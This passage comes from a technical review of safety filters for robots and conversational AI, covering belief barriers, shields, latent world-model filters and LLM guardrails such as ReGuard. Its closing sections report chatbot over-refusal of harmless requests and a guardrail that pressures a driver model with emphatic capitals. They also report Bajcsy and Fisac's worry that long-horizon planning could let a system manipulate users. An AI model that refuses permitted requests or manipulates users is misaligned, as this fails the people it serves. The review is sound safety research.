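Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova use three controllers. The first steers towards the goal as if the mean of the belief were the robot's true position. The second changes the first controller's action when the robot needs to gather information. The third, a belief barrier filter, checks the resulting action.

The information controller uses a control Lyapunov function, a number W that measures how far a system is from a desired condition. Here the desired condition is that the robot is 99% sure of its position to within a set radius. While W is above zero, the controller picks the action closest to the goal-seeking one for which

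average of W after the next reading ≤ c × W now

where c is less than 1. The team trains W by reinforcement learning, with a penalty at every step until the robot has located itself. W therefore reflects what a whole series of future readings will reveal. The learning-aware part of the system is in the task policy, as in SHARP, and the filter remains static from one reading to the next.

The table gives results from 100 runs of each of two simulated tasks. In the line task, the robot starts anywhere between −10 and 10 and has to stop near 0 without reaching 10, but its readings are most accurate right beside the forbidden zone. In the antenna task, the robot measures only its distance from an antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal without ever being unsafe.

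| Controllers used | Line, safe | Line, success | Antenna, safe | Antenna, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking only | 100% | 51% | 37% | 33% |
| With the filter | 100% | 51% | 98% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 3% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| With both | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

In the antenna task, the filter alone kept the robot safe, but the robot succeeded only 5% of the time because its position estimate stayed too uncertain for it to pass the forbidden area. Adding information gathering raised the success rate to 95% without making the robot less safe. The comparison with tree-search solvers is weaker evidence, because those solvers limit the average cost rather than the probability of failure, and their reward for being near the goal discourages detours. They succeeded in at most 56% of line runs and never in the antenna task.

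The filter also limits the risk over the whole interval between sensor readings. Earlier belief barriers limited the risk only at each moment, so the total risk over a mission could be much higher. The new filter records each particle's smallest safety margin since the last reading. With 1,000 particles and a 1% risk limit, it has to keep the 991 safest out of the forbidden area for the whole interval. By the conformal argument used to certify Hu's filter, the robot itself then stays safe during that interval with at least 99% probability.

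The guaranteed probability of staying safe over M intervals is 0.99 to the power M. At five readings per second, ten seconds contain 50 intervals, so the guarantee falls to 61%, although the simulated robots stayed safe far more often than that. To guarantee 99% over ten seconds, the designer would have to limit the risk per interval to 0.02%, which takes about 5,000 particles. The paper's formula for this limit contains a mistake and would give 8.8%, which would guarantee only a 1% chance of staying safe. The proof again assumes that no reading moves the belief into the unsafe set.

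A third simulated task shows how much the result depends on the task policy. The robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and the filter allowed a 10% risk per interval. When the information controller required fast learning, the robot stayed safe in 97% of runs and travelled about 7.2 metres. With a weaker requirement and the same filter, it stayed safe in 88% of runs and travelled 4.2 metres. This supports Wan and colleagues' objection that a safety rate measured with one task policy may not hold for another.

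The controllers can also conflict. In one run, a bump left the belief with several peaks, and the filter kept blocking the direction that the goal-seeking controller proposed, so the robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova now check whether W has stopped falling for more than a second and, if so, send the robot in the direction that reduces W fastest. This worked in the example, but they don't prove that it always will.

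They also tested the system on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The platform represented a spacecraft robot whose cameras have failed and which can detect only its impacts with the walls. The robot bumped into the top wall to find its vertical position, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again before entering the repair station. The system used 8,000 particles, and ran the filter 50 times a second and the information controller 10 times a second. They had trained W entirely in simulation.

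### Shields that ignore probabilities

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield, or safety filter, for POMDPs. The shield tracks which states are possible, but not how probable they are. It accounts for what the system will learn, because it permits an action only if it is safe in every possible state and there will be another acceptable action whatever the system observes next.

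Suppose a warehouse robot is about to enter a one-way aisle, which could be aisle A or aisle B. It must turn left or right at the far end. A left turn from aisle A would take it off the edge of a loading dock, as would a right turn from aisle B. A marker halfway along identifies the aisle.

If the robot always reads the marker correctly, the set {A, B} becomes either {A} or {B} before the turn. A safe turn exists in both cases, so the shield permits entry.

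If the robot misreads the marker once in a thousand times, both aisles remain possible after either reading, so the shield blocks entry. A filter that required a 99% chance of safety would permit entry. Even if ten independent markers all agreed, making the odds about 10³⁰ to 1, the shield would still treat both aisles as possible.

Finally, suppose dirt hides the marker half the time but the robot never misreads it. The shield blocks entry if the robot has to keep moving, because the robot might not see the marker. If the robot can wait at the marker for another look, the shield permits entry, since waiting is safe in both aisles.

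Ignoring probabilities makes the computation much smaller. With 20 possible locations there are about a million sets of possible states, and the robot may be able to reach only some of them. If the filter stored beliefs instead, with each probability rounded to a whole percentage, there would be more than a billion trillion possible beliefs. The number of sets still doubles with each added location. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) is about building shields from smaller parts.

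The designer also needs less information, because the shield depends only on which movements and observations can occur. Its guarantee holds even if every probability in the model is wrong, provided that the model includes all of these possibilities. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, which can be allowed to fail occasionally. They are more doubtful about driving, where a statistical assessment can miss rare but deadly events.

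This approach makes the filter less permissive, especially with the kind of sensor noise that belief barriers are designed for. That noise follows a bell curve, which never reaches zero, so no reading rules out any position and the set of possible states never shrinks. The designer can cut off the tails, for instance by treating errors above four standard deviations as impossible. The set then shrinks with each reading, but the guarantee holds only while no error exceeds the cutoff.

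In experiments by Carr and colleagues, a shield kept agents safe while they learned and could help them learn faster and perform better in the end. Agents trained with the shield also stayed safe without it, so a designer could eventually turn off a shield that was too conservative. Safety would then depend entirely on the learned policy.

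## Camera-based robots: filters that use a learned internal state

The filters described so far start from a failure set that an engineer can write down, such as the positions where two cars overlap. Nobody has a formula for when an open bag of sweets will spill, although anyone can recognise spilled sweets in a photograph. Spilling depends on how the bag folds and where the sweets lie inside it, which the robot can't see. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for such failures, with the state, its dynamics and the failure set all learned from camera images.

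### A value function over predicted images

The filter depends on a world model, a neural network trained on recordings of a robot's images and actions. Its encoder compresses recent images and actions into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, so engineers can simulate a sequence of actions without moving the robot.

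A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images that people have labelled as safe or failed, takes the place of the safety margin g. It outputs a negative number for a failure. The value equation is then

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of the average of V(z′) }

where the average runs over the next latent states that the transition model predicts. The equation has no opponent, and it uses an average where the earlier ones used a worst case. A latent state can contain almost 100,000 numbers, so the team approximates V by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

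The first test of the method used a simulated car whose true safe set could be computed on a grid. The filter, which received only an image and the car's heading, classified 97.6% of states correctly. The same learning method classified 98.0% correctly when given the true state.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, although it could touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. The table gives results from 50 runs. SQRL is an earlier method that overrides the task policy when the estimated risk of failure exceeds a limit.

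| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the hardware test, the team recorded 1,300 interactions with an open bag of Skittles, including 150 deliberate spills. They trained one task policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. A better task policy dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

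The same filter worked with bags of other colours and a different tabletop. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented these bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

Two follow-ups change other parts of the design. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify at runtime, with an image, which failure to avoid. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) corrects actions smoothly, whereas the original filter switches to the fallback policy.

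### Treating the model's ignorance as a hazard

A world model also makes predictions about situations missing from its training data, and these predictions can be absurd. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that the training data never covered. The model predicts that the car will next be back in a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions learns that entering the region is harmless.

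Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. The disagreement u leaves out the randomness that each network itself predicts, so an outcome that is random but familiar doesn't count as ignorance. The filter then uses the margin

min{ ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a scaling factor. Any transition with u above ε now counts as a failure, and V also rules out states from which the robot can't avoid one. The team sets ε by conformal prediction, so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but gives no bound on the hazards the filter misses.

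In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement as a hazard | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With total variance as a hazard | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Avoiding unfamiliar transitions cut failures by a third, but the filter intervened five times as often. The version in the last row, which doesn't separate ignorance from randomness, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. On a real robot arm, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had collapsed a Jenga tower. The uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the original latent filter.

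The filter can also keep a robot away from what it needs to learn. Seo and colleagues suggest that future robots could explore by using u as a reward, which would send them towards the transitions this filter forbids. The networks in their current system don't change during operation, so if the filter blocks a robot from lifting a stiff bag today, it will block the same lift next month, however many lifts the robot has observed. Looking ahead at future observations wouldn't help this robot as it would the car on the two-sided road, which had a good model and only needed a reading. The robot's networks have to be retrained on new data.

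The networks can agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter from Huriot and colleagues also failed in this test because it compares the value function with its own later estimates, and the two can match even when both are wrong.

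Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next image. It then considers every latent state within a radius based on recent errors and uses the lowest value of V among them. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew and the filter steered away in time. But V never changes, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the errors may grow later. The filter is therefore still a static filter that updates between decisions, like the lookup that switched from a dry road to a wet one, and it can react only once the car is slipping.

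### Hazards the sensor cannot show

A drone with a noisy position sensor has a variable for its position and can track the uncertainty in that variable. A world model learns its own variables from the recordings, so if the images don't reveal a quantity, the latent state may not represent it at all. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests two cases of this problem on a real robot arm.

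In the first, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with a colour camera and a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. That filter intervened, often well before the limit, but its fallback policy left the pan in place. In one comparison, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would cause overheating.

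The remedy was to use the thermal camera only in training. The encoder still received only colour images, but the team trained the world model to reconstruct the thermal images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it still couldn't detect how hot the wax was. Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes, and get about 0.15 for this encoder, against 0.80 for thermal images. The filter therefore lifted the pan earlier than the filter with both cameras and at more varied temperatures, so the extra training seems to have taught it to lift the pan but not when to lift it.

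In the second case, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not what was in the bottle. When the bottle was full, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

This time the team kept the world model unchanged and used conformal prediction to choose a stricter threshold, aiming to let through at most 12% of spills. They then tested each filter on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

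| Sensors | Poured, full bottle | Poured, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the filter with touch, but it blocked 82% of harmless pours. A better network could hardly improve on this, because the inequality from Wan and colleagues implies that a filter that can't tell the two bottles apart must permit the pour equally often for both. The camera-only filter permitted 14% of harmful pours and 18% of harmless ones, which are equal within sampling error. The filter with touch permitted 14% and 60%, and this gap implies a distinguishability of at least about 0.46.

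A person would answer the question by weighing the bottle in their hand. Udupa and Fu's monitor chooses its sensor readings to answer such questions, but the rice filter only accepts or rejects the motions that the task policy proposes.

### Hazards the encoder leaves out

Sometimes the image shows the hazard but the encoder discards it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the images, but a world model can learn to predict its own next latent state well without representing the block.

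The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter using the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped. With a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels and placed beside the world model, the filter decided correctly in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

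To measure how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a given latent state, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazards must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse 96% to 97% of safe actions with the world model's latent state and 44% to 46% with the separate encoder's.

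A practical filter can make finer distinctions within a cell. When the team calibrated such filters to accept 2% of hazards, the one using the world model's latent state refused 30% of safe actions, and the one using the separate encoder refused 16%. The planner reached 39% of the reachable goals with the latent-state filter and 72% with the separate-encoder filter, as many as with no filter. However, the ball touched a wall in 1% of runs with the latent-state filter and 6% with the separate-encoder filter.

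Missing information doesn't explain the whole difference, because the same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions even when it received the true state, which includes the block's position. The separate encoder probably also presents the information in a form that is easier to learn from.

The experiment also shows a weakness of certificates that average over all hazards. The filter using the world model's latent state met its 2% target overall but accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

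### Does the look-ahead include what the robot will see?

A latent state is an information state, since the encoder builds it from past images and actions. For the filter to be learning-aware, its look-ahead must also include future images that could resolve uncertainty. The experiments above don't test whether it does, but the way engineers train the world models suggests that the answer depends on the type of model.

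The block-lifting and wax filters use recurrent models, which predict a probability distribution over next latent states. Training pushes this distribution towards the latent states that the encoder produces after it receives the next image, so each simulated next state is a sample of the information the robot might have after that image. If the image would resolve an uncertainty, the samples should fall into separate groups, and V can be based on a different action in each.

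On the two-sided road, such a filter would simulate "left" and "right" readings equally often. With the 90% camera, the better swerve after either reading has an average value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the filter would let the car enter. This filter is therefore learning-aware in principle, even though nobody gave it an explicit belief or an update rule.

The model behind the Skittles filter predicts a single next state and is trained to minimise squared error. When two outcomes are equally likely, the prediction with the smallest expected error is halfway between them. The simulated car would therefore enter the road and get a reading that points to neither side. If V treats this midpoint as even odds, each swerve is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the filter stops the car. The filter is thus static when the uncertainty affects which action is safe. The rice filter is also static,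 because it simulates a fixed sequence of 16 actions and can't change the sequence in response to what happens.

Even the recurrent models can predict only the kind of learning that appears in their training recordings. If those recordings never show the robot weighing a bottle before pouring, a model has no data for predicting that weighing would help.

The value equation also takes an average, so an action can have a positive value despite a high chance of collision. With the 60% camera, entering has a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, although the car would hit the person four times in ten. The block-lifting filter required a value above 0.4 and the wax filter one above 0.3, and either threshold would stop the car here. The filter for pulling out the middle block required only 0.1, which would let the car enter. With margins of +1 and −1, even a threshold of 0.4 allows any chance of collision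 below 30%.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the average with a worst case. In one example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate but cannot see how oily the spatula is. An adversary picks the worst next latent state from a set of plausible ones. Seo and Bajcsy calibrate this set on recordings and exclude unfamiliar states, because the adversary would otherwise pick physically impossible outcomes. In hardware tests of the safety filter, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

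The robot still chooses its next action after the adversary has moved, so this kind of look-ahead can include learning. But the limit of the plausible set then has the same effect as the threshold for discarding a type. On the two-sided road, the filter would stop the car if the set included the one-in-ten misreading; otherwise, the car would enter and hit the person in a tenth of all runs.

Such assumptions are easier to inspect in a belief-space filter, because its update rule is a known part of the robot's software, while the corresponding rule in a latent filter is spread through the weights of the transition model. Hu suggests that the test developed for belief-space filters could also lead to guarantees for latent filters. That test needs a score for how reliable the inference is from each starting state. Disagreement between networks might serve as that score, but it would miss errors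 that all the networks share, as it did in the slippery zone.

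## Conversational AI: filters that must infer what a user intends

Unlike a robot whose camera can show that sweets have spilled, a chatbot usually can't observe the harm it causes, because the harm happens later, when someone acts on what it wrote. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot gives the seemingly harmless instruction to put a bowl in the microwave, the child may use a metal one.

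Bajcsy and Fisac, who both worked on *Deception Game*, propose putting a safety filter around generative AI. Their paper is a roadmap, with definitions, a theorem and a few trial prompts to GPT-4, but no working filter.

### A conversation as a game

The players are the AI system and the user. The user has beliefs and intentions that the system can't observe. The system has an information state z, which for a chatbot could be the list of numbers into which a language model encodes the conversation so far. The safety value function is

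V(z) = max over a of min over h in A(z) of min{ ℓ(z), average of V(z′) }

where a is the system's reply and h is what the user does in response, such as sending a message or buying something. The safety margin ℓ(z) is negative when the system assesses that the user may have come to harm. A(z) is the set of responses the filter guards against, given what the system has learned about this user. The average is over anything else the system may observe, such as a web page.

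The proposed filter is learning-aware because the new information state z′ includes the user's response. The safe set contains every information state z from which the system has some way of replying that avoids harm whatever the user does within A(z).

The filter has the same parts as a robot's, and the same kind of guarantee follows from Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem. The conversation stays out of the failure set if the monitor correctly approves the fallback policy at the start and the user's responses stay within A(z).

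However, the failure set here consists of states in which *the system* judges that harm may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may not detect the effect of a racist remark on its reader. That conversation would count as safe under the theorem.

They also expect filters built from learned components to offer only statistical assurances, which do not rule out rare disasters. They worry about misuse too, because a system that can plan many turns ahead could also manipulate its users.

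### A guardrail that recovers

A team that included Bajcsy and Fisac built a first version the following year. Developers of language models call their filters guardrails, and most guardrails flag and block bad outputs. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing is sometimes dangerous too. For example, a language model steering a car towards an obstacle can't keep the car safe by declining to answer.

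Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with about a billion parameters. Such a model normally scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) by how well it continues the text. They retrain the model by reinforcement learning so that the score instead approximates the safety value of choosing that token. The monitor intervenes when the score is negative, and the fallback action is the token with the highest score.

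In the first test, a simulated car had to pass two round obstacles. Each model received a written description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows how each model did when it drove the whole way.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the same way, but given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
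| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the driver that had the exact state. The GPT models had no training on the task and little or no time to reason, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model could do. ReGuard's monitor also underestimated risk, flagging only 56% of the actions that would have led to a failure ReGuard's own fallback couldn't prevent.

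Pandya and colleagues then let other language models drive, with a guardrail that could override them. For comparison, they trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing flag-and-block guardrail, to detect actions that would cause a collision at the next step. Even with a good recovery policy, this version barely raised the success rate, because by the time it flagged an action, the car often could no longer avoid the obstacle.

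In a shopping task, the guardrail had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. The guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the untrained version of the guardrail's small model succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to show a difference between them.

The third task is the closest to a conversation, because the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. The advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. A second version of the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, and its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Pandya and colleagues gave the guardrail the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so the task tested only whether the guardrail could get the driver to follow that advice. With the second driver, the guardrail stressed the danger and wrote the manoeuvre in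 capitals. This emphasis is useful before a crash, but it is also a small example of the persuasion that Bajcsy and Fisac worry about.

ReGuard has no formal guarantee and needs a simulator that reports when harm has occurred. Its look-ahead could in principle account for future learning, since each new observation becomes part of its information state. But none of the tasks depends on finding out what a user intends, so the experiments test only foresight and recovery.

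Other groups apply the same mathematics to the text a model is writing. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) treats harmful responses as the failure set and computes which of the model's internal states lead to them. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses control barrier functions to push a model's internal states back into a learned safe region. Such methods look ahead to how the model's answer will continue, but not to how the user will respond.

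Guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions have also become more common. *JANUS* (2026) reports fewer successful attacks on four benchmarks, with no loss of usefulness on harmless tasks. *SafePred* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, finds that such a guardrail is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its written safety policy. *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that using a language model to predict the consequences of every action can require a lot of computation. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for mainly measuring final outcomes and rarely examining how predictions led to decisions.

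### Looking ahead over a relationship

In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) built a filter that does track a hidden fact about the user. They want to prevent emotional dependence on a chatbot, which can develop over many harmless-looking messages. They divide the relationship into five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to replacing human relationships with it, and treat the last stage as the failure set.

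After each message, the filter updates its estimate of the user's stage. It then evaluates plans, which are sequences of up to seven reply strategies such as agreeing, challenging a claim or directing the user towards other people. It permits a strategy only if at least one plan that starts with it has at least a 95% chance of avoiding the last stage over eight turns. The plan must meet this standard under each of three models of how the user might react.

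The seven-step planner and a simpler filter, which also remembers the conversation but looks only one turn ahead, each handled 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns. When directing users towards other people worked well, one conversation ended in harm with the planner and three with the simpler filter. When it worked less well, the planner still had one, but the simpler filter had 54. The replies were about equally helpful in both cases. Looking further ahead therefore mattered most when a mistake was hard to undo.

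The planner's look-ahead is still static because each plan is a fixed sequence, which can't prescribe one reply if the user mentions seeing friends and another if they don't. The filter makes a new plan after every message, but it would still assign no value to asking a question.

### A question that changes what is safe to say

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to locate his wife's phone. He may be helping her find a lost phone, or he may want to track her secretly. Based on similar requests, the filter estimates an 80% chance that the phone is lost and a 20% chance that he wants to track her secretly. It may permit an answer only if the probability of harm is at most 5%.

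A filter that judges the message alone calculates a 20% risk and refuses. A static look-ahead over several turns doesn't help, because the estimated risk stays at 20% at every turn.

A learning-aware filter can consider asking whether his wife is there and wants help finding the phone. The question itself gives nothing away. Suppose 90% of the users with a lost phone would say yes, and 10% of those who want to track someone would. After a "yes", the probability of tracking is

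0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7%

so the filter lets the chatbot answer. After a "no", the probability is 69%, and the filter refuses. The question leads to a useful answer for nine in ten of the users with a lost phone, whereas the static filter turns them all away.

A filter can permit the question without looking ahead at learning, because the chatbot can still refuse after the reply, just as a car that can still stop after a camera reading may safely wait for it. Looking ahead at learning matters when the filter has to choose a replacement for the blocked answer. A static filter predicts that asking and refusing both end in refusal. If the filter also has the goal of helping the user, as the filter in *Deception Game* had a target to reach, a look-ahead that accounts for learning shows that asking is better.

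Sometimes the chatbot doesn't need to ask a question. It could explain how the wife can sign in and locate the phone herself, which helps with a lost phone but is of little use for secret tracking. Similarly, in the microwave example, "use a microwave-safe bowl" is good advice whatever bowl the child was going to use. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) takes a related approach, training models on whether their output is safe rather than on whether to comply or refuse.

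### When the user may be lying

The calculation assumes that only one in ten of the users who want to track someone will lie. If more than about 19% of them do, the risk after a "yes" exceeds 5% and the filter has to refuse again. If they say "yes" as often as everyone else, no filter can use the reply to tell the two groups apart. A user can lie by typing a false sentence, which is easier than moving in a misleading way, as a pedestrian had to do to deceive the car in *Deception Game*.

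Bajcsy and Fisac's equation guards against this by taking the worst response in A(z). But if A(z) always allows for a false "yes", the question is useless, because secret tracking remains possible after either reply. For the question to help, the filter has to rule out some possibilities as too unlikely, and its guarantee then depends on an inference hypothesis about people's honesty.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest clarification helps. They simulated conversations about 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. In some conversations the user explained the purpose, and in others the user only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk. For each request, they listed the harmless information the user needed and counted how much of it the model gave.

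GPT-5.4 gave 31% of this information in its first response. By the end of the conversation, it had given 65% if the user had explained and 43% if not. Across the 14 models tested, the first response gave 11% to 38%, and conversations with an explanation gave 37% to 75%.

Explanations also made the worst response in a conversation 0.4 to 1.3 points more harmful on a five-point scale. All the simulated users were innocent, so the study doesn't show how often a false explanation would succeed.

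In these conversations, the user volunteered the explanation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models seldom ask for one, even when they detect that a question is ambiguous. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) argues that tests should cover the whole policy, including when to ask, how to use the reply and when to stop.

Telling a model to ask users about missing context may not be enough for it to judge what they intend. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions to ask one question whenever missing context could change the safe response. According to its title, system prompts affect how cautious a model is more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

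### No physics of conversation

Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance from its speed and brakes, but nobody has a similar equation for how a person will respond to a sentence. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate possible responses. However, a sample can easily omit a rare response, and the theorem covers only responses in A(z). If the designer instead allows for everything a person could conceivably do, the filter would block almost all advice, because almost any advice might lead to harm.

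Picano and Niyato base some of their user model on published statistics. They assume, for example, that a reply encouraging attachment makes a user 7.4 times as likely to move to the next stage as a neutral reply does. But they found no published figure for how often users move up a stage after a neutral reply, so they chose 6% and adjusted it for how susceptible each user was. Their safety bound holds for three user models with parameters within 25% of the chosen values. The bound doesn't apply if real users become attached much faster. They say the method still needs validation on data collected from real users over time.

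### Defining harm

A shopping budget has a clear safety margin, which is the budget minus the total in the cart, but psychological harm has no such measure. Bajcsy and Fisac list several ways to define a failure set: rules that society agrees on, common sense extracted from a language model, direct feedback from the user, and "need reading", in which the system infers a person's needs from their behaviour.

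In a test of the common-sense option, GPT-4 was given a conversation in which a chatbot helps a child make popcorn in a microwave without asking what the bowl is made of. GPT-4's output included the risk that the bowl might not be microwave-safe, but it also listed trapped steam and a cooking time that might be too long. A filter that treated every such possibility as a failure would block most recipes.

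ReGuard's definition of harm is fixed during training, which Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that lets a user state the constraint in words. A robot arm using it avoids the named object but still touches harmless ones. A constraint on a conversation, such as "don't make me dependent on you", is much harder to check than "don't touch that cup".

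### A model of the user

Inferring a user's needs also creates a privacy problem. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a future chatbot picks up cues that a topic distresses a user, possibly because of a trauma they have never disclosed. To act on these cues, the filter has to store a guess about the trauma in its information state, where the company running the chatbot could read it.

Such guesses can also be wrong. In one set of Picano and Niyato's simulations, the stage their filter ranked most likely was incorrect on 44% of turns. The filter could still keep most users safe because it accounted for the other stages, but someone reading its records might mistake the stage ranked most likely for the actual one.

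Deleting the belief after every conversation would protect the user's privacy but keep the filter from detecting dependence that builds up over months. For a request like the one about the phone, the filter can ask the user for the fact it needs, and the user can decide whether to disclose it.
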